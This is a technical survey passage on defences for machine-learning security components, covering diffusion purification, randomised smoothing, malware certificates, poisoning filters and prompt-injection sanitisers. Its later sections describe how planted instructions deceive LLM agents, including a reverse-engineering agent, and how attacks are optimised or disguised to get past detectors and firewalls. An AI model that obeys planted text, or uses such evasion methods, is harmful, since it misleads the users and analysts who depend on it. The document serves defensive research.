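| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, original evaluation | 70.6% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | about 47% |
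| Kassis and colleagues, all ten purified copies must be right | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten copies | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth changes, majority vote of 128 copies | 3.1% |

The rows don't all use the same classifier, and the attack in the last row is limited by a measure of how different the image looks to a person, rather than by a cap on the change to each colour value. That attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise doesn't easily remove. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% for all three classifiers tested. Phishers who crop and blur their pages don't keep to a cap on pixel changes either, so the result is relevant even though DiffPure was never claimed to withstand this exact attack.

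Kassis and colleagues attribute this to the denoiser being a neural network itself, which attackers can fool like any other. An attack that follows the gradient through the whole process steers the purifier into generating an image of the wrong class, rather than only trying to slip noise past it.

They also retested MimicDiffusion, a later purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its developers had reported about 92% accuracy under attack. The gradient through the guidance requires a calculation that standard software switches off by default. Once the researchers restored it, accuracy fell to 3–4% if every copy had to be classified correctly, and to 26–28% by majority vote. This was another case of gradient masking, which researchers had described at least four years earlier.

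Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees that early results were too optimistic. *FlowPure* (2025) and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) both say so while studying or proposing purifiers of their own. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) helps explain why. JPEG compression and simple filters change an image little, so an attacker can compute gradients as if they did nothing, as BPDA does. Diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, so the same approximation gives a poor gradient. The results in *DiffBreak* are consistent with this. Against DiffPure with majority voting, BPDA left accuracy at 72%, while the exact gradient reduced it to 39%.

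Purification does force attackers to use a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a diffusion purifier that started from 64 images and took two days on two high-end graphics processors, or about an hour and a half of processor time per image. That might deter someone sending a million different spam images, but not someone with one valuable target.

The computation required also limits what researchers can test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested a purifier for a real security component, a detector of faked speech, but left one rival out of the adaptive test because attacking it would have taken too much computation. Under an adaptive attack, the new purifier had no consistent advantage over simple audio transformations. On one detector, it had the lowest combined error on clean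 and attacked recordings, at 14.2%, compared with 15.8% for the best simple transformation and 18.3% for DiffPure. On another detector, a simple transformation did better, with an error of 20% compared with 25% for the new purifier.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied purifiers for web pages that AI agents view as images. When its adaptive attack ran longer on 20 pages, accuracy fell by a further 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another. In a test on only ten pages, the two purifiers kept accuracies of 30% and 35% even when the attack could shift colour values by half their full range. An attack with that much freedom should have lowered accuracy further, so these purifiers are probably weaker than the main results imply.

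The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken the two main diffusion purifiers for text, though it calls such an attack a straightforward extension of the work on images.

### Randomised smoothing

All these defences invite the objection that a better attack may come along. *Randomised smoothing* answers it with a *certificate*, a proof that no change to the input within a stated size can alter the decision. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It works as follows:

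1. Train a classifier on inputs with random noise added, so that it copes with noise.
2. Given a new input, make many copies and add fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
3. Classify all the copies and choose the most common label.
4. Use the counts to calculate *p*, a cautious lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If *p* isn't above one half, abstain.
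5. Otherwise, report the label with the certified radius.

With two classes, the radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and R ≈ 0.64.

The proof rests on how much two overlapping clouds of noise can differ. If an attacker moves the input by a distance *d*, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but most of it still covers the same ground. In the worst case, the probability of the winning label falls from *p* to

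Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p), which is the radius. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, on hiding its gradients or on the attacker's skill, so even a better attack can't succeed inside the radius.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly can change each value by about 0.012, or 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The DiffPure tests allowed changes of up to 8 per value on that scale.

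A defender can increase σ, but the classifier then has to recognise inputs under heavier noise and makes more mistakes. Taking more copies increases the radius only slowly. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the lower limit on *p* at 99.9% confidence is 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 10,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would be 1.60.

### Certificates for malware detectors

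Gaussian noise makes no sense for a program, because adding a fraction such as 0.3 to a machine instruction is meaningless. An attacker can also insert bytes, which shifts everything after them. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures changes by *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-byte deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one file into another. It deletes bytes at random instead of adding noise.

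RS-Del makes 1,000 copies of a file and deletes each byte with the same high probability, such as 99.5%. A neural network called MalConv, which reads raw bytes, judges each shortened copy, and the copies vote. A further 4,000 copies provide the lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, μ. After *r* edits, that share is still at least

μ − 1 + (deletion probability)ʳ

The last term is the chance that random deletion removes all *r* of the changed bytes, in which case the network never sees them. With two classes and an ordinary majority vote, the certificate holds while the whole expression stays at or above one half:

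r = log(1.5 − μ) ÷ log(deletion probability), rounded down

If every copy agreed and μ were exactly 1, a deletion probability of 99.5% would give a radius of 138 bytes. At μ = 0.9, the radius would be 101 bytes.

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on two collections of Windows files, Sleipnir2 and VTFeed. They compiled Sleipnir2 from public sources. VTFeed came from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus products.

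| Files | Bytes deleted | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none (undefended) | 98.9% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | none (undefended) | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

Surprisingly, a classifier can work with 99.5% of each file missing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the votes together draw on nearly the whole file, that signs of malware often occur in several places, and that these collections may be easy to classify. VTFeed, for instance, leaves out doubtful cases by including only files that at least 40 antivirus products flagged as malicious or that none did.

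Even so, the loss of accuracy on VTFeed is serious. The researchers fixed the false-positive rate at 0.5%, so nearly all the extra mistakes must be missed malware. An accuracy of 86.9% means the defended model misses roughly a quarter of malicious files, compared with under 2% for the undefended model.

Few attackers want to make a harmless file look malicious, so a defender can give up some protection against that to get a larger radius for malware. If RS-Del flags a file whenever more than 5% of its copies look malicious, the median radius for malicious Sleipnir2 files rises from 137 to 578 bytes, while for harmless files it falls to 10. Huang and colleagues adjusted the underlying network to compensate, which kept the false-positive rate at 0.5% and the share of missed malware at about 7%.

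Certification is slow. Processing the VTFeed test files took 500 hours at a deletion rate of 97%, compared with 4 minutes for the undefended model. At about 65 seconds per file, one machine would need about two years to certify the million files in the earlier base-rate example. The code was unoptimised, and a detector could save time by taking the vote without calculating a certificate each time, but the vote alone took more than 10 seconds for a one-megabyte file.

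### Why a small certificate doesn't stop a large change

A radius of 137 bytes has some value. Many commercial scanners use rules that look for particular byte patterns, and Huang and colleagues found that 83% of matches in one widely used rule set depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could evade most of those rules with a change that RS-Del can often certify against.

But a malware author can change more than 137 bytes. Each added byte counts as an edit, so a file padded with whole sections of harmless programs is far outside the certified radius. Huang and colleagues ran five published attacks, with no limit on edits, against a version of RS-Del that deletes 97% of bytes and can certify robustness to at most 22 edits.

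| Attack | Median change | Success on Sleipnir2, undefended → RS-Del | Success on VTFeed, undefended → RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |
| Alters unused DOS header bytes | 58 bytes | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Moves code around (white-box) | 17 kilobytes | 74% → 57% | 94% → 75% |
| Fills unused space (white-box) | 35 kilobytes | 58% → 85% | 96% → 44% |
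| Appends sections of harmless files | 2.1 megabytes | 99% → 54% | 76% → 100% |

Attacks small enough for a certificate to cover hardly ever worked, even against the undefended model. The attacks that did work changed thousands or millions of bytes, and against those RS-Del sometimes made the model harder to fool and sometimes easier. Huang and colleagues suspect that the largest attacks add so much harmless-looking material that it outweighs the evidence of malware.

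RS-Del can't provide a useful certificate against 2.1 million edits by deleting more bytes. A certificate is possible only if at least half of the shortened copies contain none of the attacker's bytes. To meet that condition, RS-Del would have to delete so much that, on average, less than one byte of a two-megabyte file survived, which is too little for any classifier to recognise malware.

A different kind of guarantee works better against this attacker. Huang and colleagues mention earlier malware classifiers with *monotonic* features, where adding something to a file can never lower its malware score. An attacker therefore gains nothing by appending harmless content. But the classifier can't treat any added feature as evidence that a file is safe. The guarantee also covers only monotonic features, and it doesn't cover an attacker who removes or rewrites the suspicious parts.

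### Cleaning the training data

Sanitisers can also clean training data. The usual protection against poisoning is to remove outliers before training. In a simple version, the defender calculates the average position of each class in feature space and deletes the few per cent of examples farthest from the average of their own class. Other versions delete examples that are far from their nearest neighbours, or that a model trained on all the data fits badly.

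Removing outliers works against crude poisoning, since an attacker who wants a few examples to have a large effect tends to place them far from the rest of the data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks to get past this defence. They searched for the examples that would do the most damage while still passing the filter, and placed them close together so that they looked like an ordinary cluster. This exploits a basic weakness of the defence, because the defender has to judge what is normal from data that the attacker has already contaminated.

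Koh and colleagues' attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% by adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data. The attacks got past outlier detectors based on nearest neighbours, on how badly a model fitted each example, and on a statistical summary of the main patterns in the data. Older attacks that didn't take these detectors into account failed. Removing outliers therefore doesn't guarantee protection. However, the study assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data and the test data, which is more than most spammers know, so a typical spammer might not be able to do as much damage.

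A stricter filter has a security drawback, because the first examples of a new malware family are also outliers, and a component that discards them won't learn to detect the family.

Backdoors need a separate defence, because a poisoned model may behave normally until the attacker's chosen pattern, the *trigger*, appears. For images, one option is to remove the trigger when the model is in use. *Februus* (2020), by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, finds the region that contributes most to the classifier's decision, cuts it out, and fills the hole using a generative model. This suits a small sticker or patch, but not a faint pattern spread over the whole image, because there is no single region to cut. The method also has no obvious equivalent for programs, because the bytes that most influence the decision may be the malicious code itself, and a file can't be expected to run after they are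 replaced with plausible substitutes.

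## Can instructions hidden in text be removed before a language model reads it?

An email, a web page or the text inside a program can contain an instruction aimed at the language model that will read it. A sanitiser has to remove that instruction and leave the rest of the text usable. Developers know how to solve a similar problem in databases, where commands can be hidden in ordinary text.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

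Many websites use databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. This is called *SQL injection*. One remedy is to clean the text first, for example by accepting only digits and hyphens in a phone-number field.

The better remedy is the *parameterised query*, which AppSec Adventures' *Why Prompt Injection is Fundamentally Different and More Dangerous Than SQL Injection* (2025) gives as an example of a complete fix. The application sends the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats any text placed there purely as a value.

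A language model does not separate instructions from data, since it reads everything as one sequence of tokens. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote that developers put their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt as though a firm boundary lay between them, but that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency thinks this vulnerability may never be fully mitigated and advises defenders to concentrate on limiting the damage.

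Cleaning a prompt is therefore more like checking the phone number than using the parameterised query. It is also harder because, as Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PISanitizer*, nothing in a passage's form separates an instruction from data, so a prompt sanitiser has to judge what the passage means. If an agent needs only a date or a file size from a document, a developer can reject everything else, but that filter is too narrow for an agent that has to read whole emails or programs.

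### Pattern matching and trained detectors

The simplest prompt sanitisers look for text that resembles known attacks. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, tested two of them on an agent that uses the open-weight model Qwen3-8B and the decompiler Ghidra to work out what a program does from its machine code. They built 20 programs containing planted text that made the agent describe a different program. The real and described programs were all harmless, but a malware author could use the same deception to make malware look innocent.

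The planted text imitated the markers in angle brackets that separate turns in a chat with a language model. The first defence therefore searched each program's text strings for anything in angle brackets and stopped the analysis if it found a match.

The second defence was a detector. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, converted each piece of text into 2,048 numbers, and a neural network trained on labelled examples used them to estimate the probability that the text was malicious. The system could then withhold flagged text from the agent.

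| Defence | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.951 |
| Trained detector | 1.00 | 0.833 | 0.976 |

These rates are consistent with a test set of only 41 texts, five of them malicious. In that case, pattern matching would have found three of the five, and the detector would have found all five, with one false alarm. Finding five out of five is weak evidence, because the detector's true recall could be as low as 48% by the Clopper–Pearson method used earlier.

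One false alarm among 36 harmless texts is a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If one text in a thousand contained planted instructions, a million texts would produce at most 1,000 real alarms and about 27,750 false ones. One error is too few for a precise estimate, but this evidence doesn't show that the detector is ready for large-scale use. The programs were also short C exercises like those in beginners' courses, and malware is more varied.

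Crawford and McClure then replaced the angle brackets in the 20 attacks with square ones. Pattern matching missed all 20. Eight of the altered attacks still deceived the agent, compared with all 20 of the originals. With the larger model OSS-120B, the number fell only from 13 to ten. A language model can recognise text that merely resembles a marker, and the number of possible variants is unlimited. Widening the pattern would also cause false alarms, because many Windows programs include a block of XML, which is full of paired angle brackets. The researchers expected few false alarms because such brackets are rare in C code.

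The trained detector handled the new brackets better and caught all 20 attacks in the programs' extracted strings. It did worse on decompiled code, where it flagged 15 of 24 functions with the original attacks and 17 of 24 with the square-bracket versions.

### Attacks optimised against the detector

The planted text came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps those with the best scores. To attack the detector as well as the agent, Crawford and McClure gave the algorithm a score with two parts:

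score = log(1 − P(malicious | text)) + λ log P(attacker's answer | context and text)

The first part is higher when the detector classifies the text as harmless, and the second is higher when the agent's model is more likely to give the description the attacker wants. The weight λ sets the balance between them. The attacker needs probabilities from both models to calculate this, which is more access than most malware authors would have to a commercial product.

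The algorithm found text that passed the detector and deceived the agent for all 20 programs when the detector read extracted strings, and for 13 of 20 when it read decompiled code. The paper is inconsistent about the first result, since its methods section says that no setting of λ produced text the detector accepted, and a later passage mentions two failures among 16 programs. The second result alone shows a serious weakness in the detector. In a further version of that attack, which could also choose which program to imitate, 13 of 16 attempts succeeded, and in the other three the text passed the detector but didn't deceive the agent.

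In another attack, the researchers stored the planted text in a form that the decompiler displayed but the string extractor didn't list. A detector that checked only the strings missed it, and 18 of 20 attacks deceived the agent. A sanitiser therefore has to check the text the model will read, in the same form.

Larger and better-known detectors have also failed against adaptive attackers. In the study of twelve defences described earlier, Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adaptive attack defeated DataSentinel every time. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret after reading the suspicious text, and treats a missing secret as a sign that the model followed instructions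 in the text instead.

Detectors can also fail without an adaptive attacker, if the text is unlike what they were trained on. Geng and colleagues tested three detectors on documents of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, in which most of the text was harmless even when an attack was present. DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every document, clean or contaminated. Meta's PromptGuard flagged no clean documents but missed between 50% and 99% of the contaminated ones, depending on the dataset. Geng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their choice of setup alone is unlikely to explain errors this large.

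### Language models as sanitisers

Blocking a whole document because of one bad sentence can stop an agent from doing its job. Another language model can help remove just that sentence instead. PromptArmor uses a model to identify planted instructions, and ordinary software then finds and deletes the matching text.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a *tool-output firewall* in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Each time the agent uses a tool, a second model receives the user's task and the tool's output, and rewrites the output to leave out anything that looks like a planted instruction. The agent sees only this version. A separate *tool-input firewall* removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to its tools.

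The table shows results on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The PromptArmor figures are its developers' own.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Trained detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| PromptArmor | not given | 69% | 0.5% |
| Tool-input firewall | 70% | 50% | 18% |
| Tool-output firewall | 74% | 69% | 0% |
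| Both firewalls | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The trained detector halved the number of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, it cut completed tasks from 52% to 7%. The tool-output firewall also stopped every attack on τ-bench, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than without a defence. Adding the tool-input firewall on AgentDojo did not improve security and made the agent less useful, because it removed details that some tasks needed.

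Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are too easy and partly broken, rather than concluding that the problem is solved. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, making the task impossible even if the agent ignored the attack. Fixing these attacks and some overly strict scoring raised the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack from 61% to 72%.

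Agent Security Bench had a worse flaw. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted their use as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 74% to 9%. A developer testing a defence on the original version could have credited it with stopping attacks that existed only because of the benchmark's design.

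They mainly object that the attacks are weak, since most use fixed wording or formatting that a language model easily recognises. The researchers therefore tried three kinds of attack on AgentDojo's simulated office chat, moving to the next only when the previous one failed. The first was AgentDojo's own attack. The second used seven templates that disguised the instruction as routine information, sometimes next to an obvious decoy for the sanitiser to remove. In the third, a language model that knew about the defence rewrote the attack up to ten times, using feedback on what had failed.

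| Successes at each stage | PromptArmor | Tool-output firewall |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's attack | 8% | 0% |
| Added by disguised templates | 64% | 12.5% |
| Added by adaptive rewriting | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30% |

If an attack fails in all 949 of AgentDojo's security tests, the formula for zero successes gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on its true success rate. That limit applies only to the one attack AgentDojo used, and a few better attacks raised the rate to 30% on the chat tasks.

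Bhagwatkar and colleagues call the remaining successes limited and say getting past the firewall takes a much more capable attacker. But they allowed only ten rewrites, while Nasr and colleagues allowed hundreds of queries, so 30% is better read as a minimum. More than a third of the successes also came from ready-made templates that needed no feedback from the defence.

A sanitising model can follow a planted instruction just as the agent can. It can do less damage if it has no tools, since it can't send money or delete files, but an attacker who controls it can still influence the text that reaches the agent. Datta and colleagues found a similar problem with paraphrasing, a defence in which a model rewords the text to try to break the attack. The paraphrasing model carried out the planted task itself in 82.7% of cases. The attack success rate looked low because the agent never received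 the instruction, but the agent may not have received a faithful version of the document either.

Paraphrasing also did poorly in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on realistic computing tasks such as fixing code and setting up servers. The team planted instructions in the files, settings and command output that an agent would come across while working. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models. The team then tested defences with five of the models on a smaller set of attacks and tasks, chosen because the agents were especially vulnerable to them.

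| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Labels marking where each piece of text came from | 25.7% |
| Warnings about injection in the agent's instructions | 14.3% |

Paraphrasing raised the success rate for two of the five models. The two guard models are classifiers designed to spot harmful chat, so their results are weak evidence of how well detectors built for prompt injection work. Labels and warnings, which leave the planted text in place, worked better than paraphrasing. But the attacks weren't adapted to any of these defences, and the last three defences were tested on fewer tasks for most of the models. People in Nasr and colleagues' competition beat a similar defence, which repeated the user's request. The warnings also raised task completion by 42 percentage points for one Gemini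 model and lowered it by 17 for a Gemma model.

### Finding and cutting out the suspect passage

A sanitiser can calculate which parts of a text look like planted instructions and delete only those. This leaves the rest of the text unchanged, which is useful when exact wording matters, as it does in code.

PISanitizer, the method proposed by Geng and colleagues, deliberately tells a small language model to obey any instructions it finds in the text. It then looks at the attention weights between each token and the answer the model is producing. If the text contains an instruction, its tokens should get high weights. The method works in five steps:

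1. Give the text to the small model with the order to follow any instructions in it, and let the model produce one token of output.
2. For each token in the text, average its attention weight across each layer of the model, and keep the highest of those averages.
3. Smooth the scores along the text, since an instruction is usually a run of neighbouring tokens.
4. Find the peaks, group those that are close together, and delete the highest-scoring group if it exceeds a threshold.
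5. Repeat up to five times, in case there is more than one planted instruction.

In six sets of long-document tasks, PISanitizer reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks to between 0% and 4%. It deleted 90% of the planted tokens on average, and 80% of what it deleted was planted. It deleted less than one token on average from clean documents. When Geng and colleagues ran their own version of PromptArmor on the same tasks, 24% to 75% of attacks of one standard type succeeded. This is far worse than the 0.5% PromptArmor's developers reported on AgentDojo, perhaps because the documents were much longer or because the new version differed from the original.

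Geng and colleagues argue that their method puts the attacker in a dilemma, because the more forcefully an instruction makes a model obey, the easier it is to find. But the attacker only needs an instruction that the agent obeys during its real task and that the sanitising model ignores when told to obey everything.

The researchers tried six attacks along these lines, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. But the disguise had weakened the attacks, which succeeded in only 35% to 82% of cases even with the defence switched off, compared with 96% for an ordinary optimised attack on the same tasks. Geng and colleagues say that their search had difficulty producing an attack that was both effective and hard to detect. Work on image classifiers has shown that a search can stall either because the attack is poor or because the defence is good. The tests also used the same 8-billion-parameter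 model as both sanitiser and target. An attacker might do better against a small sanitiser protecting a much larger model, by using an instruction that only the larger model can interpret.

SONAR, from Datta and colleagues, works with whole sentences. It uses a *natural language inference* model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. This model outputs only probabilities, so an attacker can't make it carry out a task, though he may still be able to fool it. For the user's instruction *I* and each sentence *Sᵢ* in the document, SONAR calculates

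align(I, Sᵢ) = P(I implies Sᵢ) − P(I contradicts Sᵢ)

suspicion of Sᵢ = z(P(Sᵢ contradicts I)) + z(−align(I, Sᵢ))

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds its average in the document. SONAR marks a sentence for deletion if its suspicion is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average, or if the model classifies it as command-like. It then extends the deletion to neighbouring sentences that fit badly with the user's instruction or are closely linked to a marked one. Without this second stage, attacks containing a command to ignore earlier instructions succeeded 25% of the time instead of 1.4%.

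Datta and colleagues' adaptive attacks on SONAR succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. The main attack added text that lowered the probability of contradiction but did not address the alignment score or the check for commands. The researchers say this is why it failed, which means that nobody has yet tested SONAR against an attack on all its signals together. They acknowledge that a more determined attacker might get through.

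They also found that changing the threshold did not affect the results, and interpret this as a sign that planted sentences stand out clearly. The shortness of the texts may partly explain this. In a text of three sentences, no sentence can be 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The clean texts in this test had 2.2 sentences on average, and the simplest attacks raised that to 3.2. When no sentence passes the threshold, SONAR marks the most suspicious one anyway, so the threshold could have little effect on many of these texts.

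Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also use attention to find planted tokens, but they train a detector on labelled attacks instead of looking for peaks. The detector needs access to the protected model's attention, so a company that uses a closed model through an online service couldn't use this method. The team claims it withstands adaptive attackers, including ones who can see inside the system. Independent researchers would need to test that claim, as they would for PISanitizer and SONAR.

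### When the deleted text is the evidence

Most of these methods assume that the document is plain data and that an instruction inside it doesn't belong there. This is reasonable for an agent that summarises news articles but not for a security component, because much of what it reads consists of instructions, such as a phishing email's request to open a link and enter a password, or a ransom note's directions for paying.

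A phishing filter that used PISanitizer might therefore delete the sentence that reads most like a command, which could be the one that shows the email is phishing. Geng and colleagues tested question answering, summaries, code completion and document retrieval, so their results don't show how often this would happen. The code completion results give some cause for concern, because after PISanitizer had removed an attack, the model's score was as low as 0.35, compared with 0.42 without an attack. The researchers suspect that PISanitizer had also deleted some of the real code, and that such tasks are sensitive to small losses.

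SONAR always marks at least one sentence, which matters more here because the sentence most at odds with its surroundings may be the one an investigator most wants to see. On clean texts, SONAR lowered task fidelity by about four percentage points. This seemingly small drop may understate the harm, because task fidelity measures whether the model still did what the user asked, not whether its answer was factually correct. A fluent incident report that lacks a crucial log entry could still get a full score.

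Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that their tool-output firewall had no false positives on AgentDojo. They also examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the firewall in place when there was no attack. In seven, the agent itself had made a mistake. In the other two, the firewall had removed something the task required, so a false-positive rate of zero doesn't guarantee that nothing useful was lost.

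An attacker can also cause such losses deliberately. Crawford and McClure's design withholds any tool output that the detector flags. A malware author could put an obvious injection inside the malicious function, and the defence would hide that function from the agent. Stopping the whole analysis avoids a wrong verdict, but it lets the attacker send as many files as he likes to the human analysts.

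A safer design keeps the original text, tells the agent that something was removed and from where, and treats the removed text as suspicious, because few legitimate programs contain messages telling an AI analyst what to conclude. Such text doesn't prove that a program is malicious, since ordinary software with AI features may contain prompts for its own language model, and security companies publish examples of attacks. A system can also lose less information by sanitising only when a separate check finds that the text has influenced the agent's next action.

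### What a cheap filter is worth

Defenders can reply that a filter doesn't have to stop every attacker to be useful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues call their firewall a very strong baseline even though they got past it. Many attackers will copy a published attack and never test it against the target. The altered phishing pages described at the start were crude, and we have no reason to assume that everyone who plants instructions will be more careful.

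Filters can also run quickly. On short passages, SONAR took about 0.04 seconds for clean text and 0.33 seconds for the slowest kind of attacked text, while PromptArmor took 0.14 seconds for clean text with a small model. PISanitizer needed about 1.8 seconds for a document of several thousand tokens, so a million such documents would take one high-end graphics processor about three weeks. A search for known patterns takes almost no computing time and could run first to remove the easy cases.

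How much protection a filter adds depends on the model and the task. Recent Gemini models already resist nearly all the attacks that Kurakin and colleagues carried over from a public competition, so a filter that stops only such attacks would add little. But in Geng and colleagues' tests on GPT-5, a simple combination of well-known tricks worked in at most 13% of cases for five types of task and in 68% for code completion. PISanitizer reduced all these rates to zero.

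A developer who trusts a filter may give the agent more freedom, which can cancel the filter's benefit. If an injection gets through, an agent that can only write a report does limited harm, but one that can delete files or approve its own commands can do a great deal. The NCSC's advice to limit the damage therefore applies however good the filter is. One way to follow it is to check the agent's output with ordinary program code, which doesn't follow instructions in the text it checks, so injected text can't change its rules.

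## How can a security component measure its own uncertainty?

Some attacks will get past any sanitiser, and some harmless files will look malicious. A component can avoid some of these errors by declining to decide doubtful cases (*abstention*, or rejection). It then needs a measure of uncertainty that is usually higher for wrong verdicts than for correct ones, and a model's raw score often isn't good enough.

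### Calibration

A detector is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For every confidence level *p*,

P(verdict is correct | confidence = p) = p

Nine in ten of the verdicts given with 90% confidence should therefore be correct. A test set is too small to check every level separately, so researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and average the gaps. This gives the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

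ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a detector gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 98% and 200 with an average confidence of 65%. If 88% of the first group and 60% of the second are correct, the ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9 percentage points.

Developers can often correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the model. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) applies two standard methods to Windows malware detectors. *Temperature scaling* divides a neural network's raw outputs by a constant *T* before turning them into probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes the network less confident but never changes which label it ranks highest. *Isotonic regression*, which the paper applies to a model made of decision trees, replaces each score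 with the proportion of files with similar scores that were malware, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability.

Both methods need labelled files that resemble those the detector will scan in use, and a difference in the base rate alone can make the result wrong. Suppose a developer calibrates on a collection that is half malware, so that 90% of files scoring 0.9 are malicious. If only one file in a thousand is malicious after deployment, and nothing else changes, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that a file scoring 0.9 is malicious falls to about 0.9%.

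Calibration alone isn't enough. If one file in a thousand is malicious, a detector that gave every file a 0.1% chance of being malicious would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish malicious files from benign ones.

### Ambiguous files and unfamiliar files

A score of 0.5 can have either of two causes. One is *aleatoric uncertainty*, where the file has features that malicious and harmless programs share, so that even a model with unlimited training data of the same kind couldn't tell them apart. The other is *epistemic uncertainty*, where the file is unlike anything in the training data, so the model hasn't learned whether such files are usually malicious. Training on more files like it would reduce this uncertainty.

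One model's score can't separate the two, but several models' scores can. The calculation uses *entropy*, which measures in bits how unpredictable a yes-or-no outcome is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. For models that give a file the probabilities p₁ to p_M,

predictive entropy = H(average of p₁, …, p_M)

expected entropy = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)

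mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy

Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty. Expected entropy measures the aleatoric part, which is high when each model's own prediction is uncertain. The difference between the two is the epistemic part, which is high when each model's prediction is confident but the predictions conflict. This difference is called mutual information because it measures how much we would learn about which model to believe if we knew the file's true label.

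| Probabilities from five models | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

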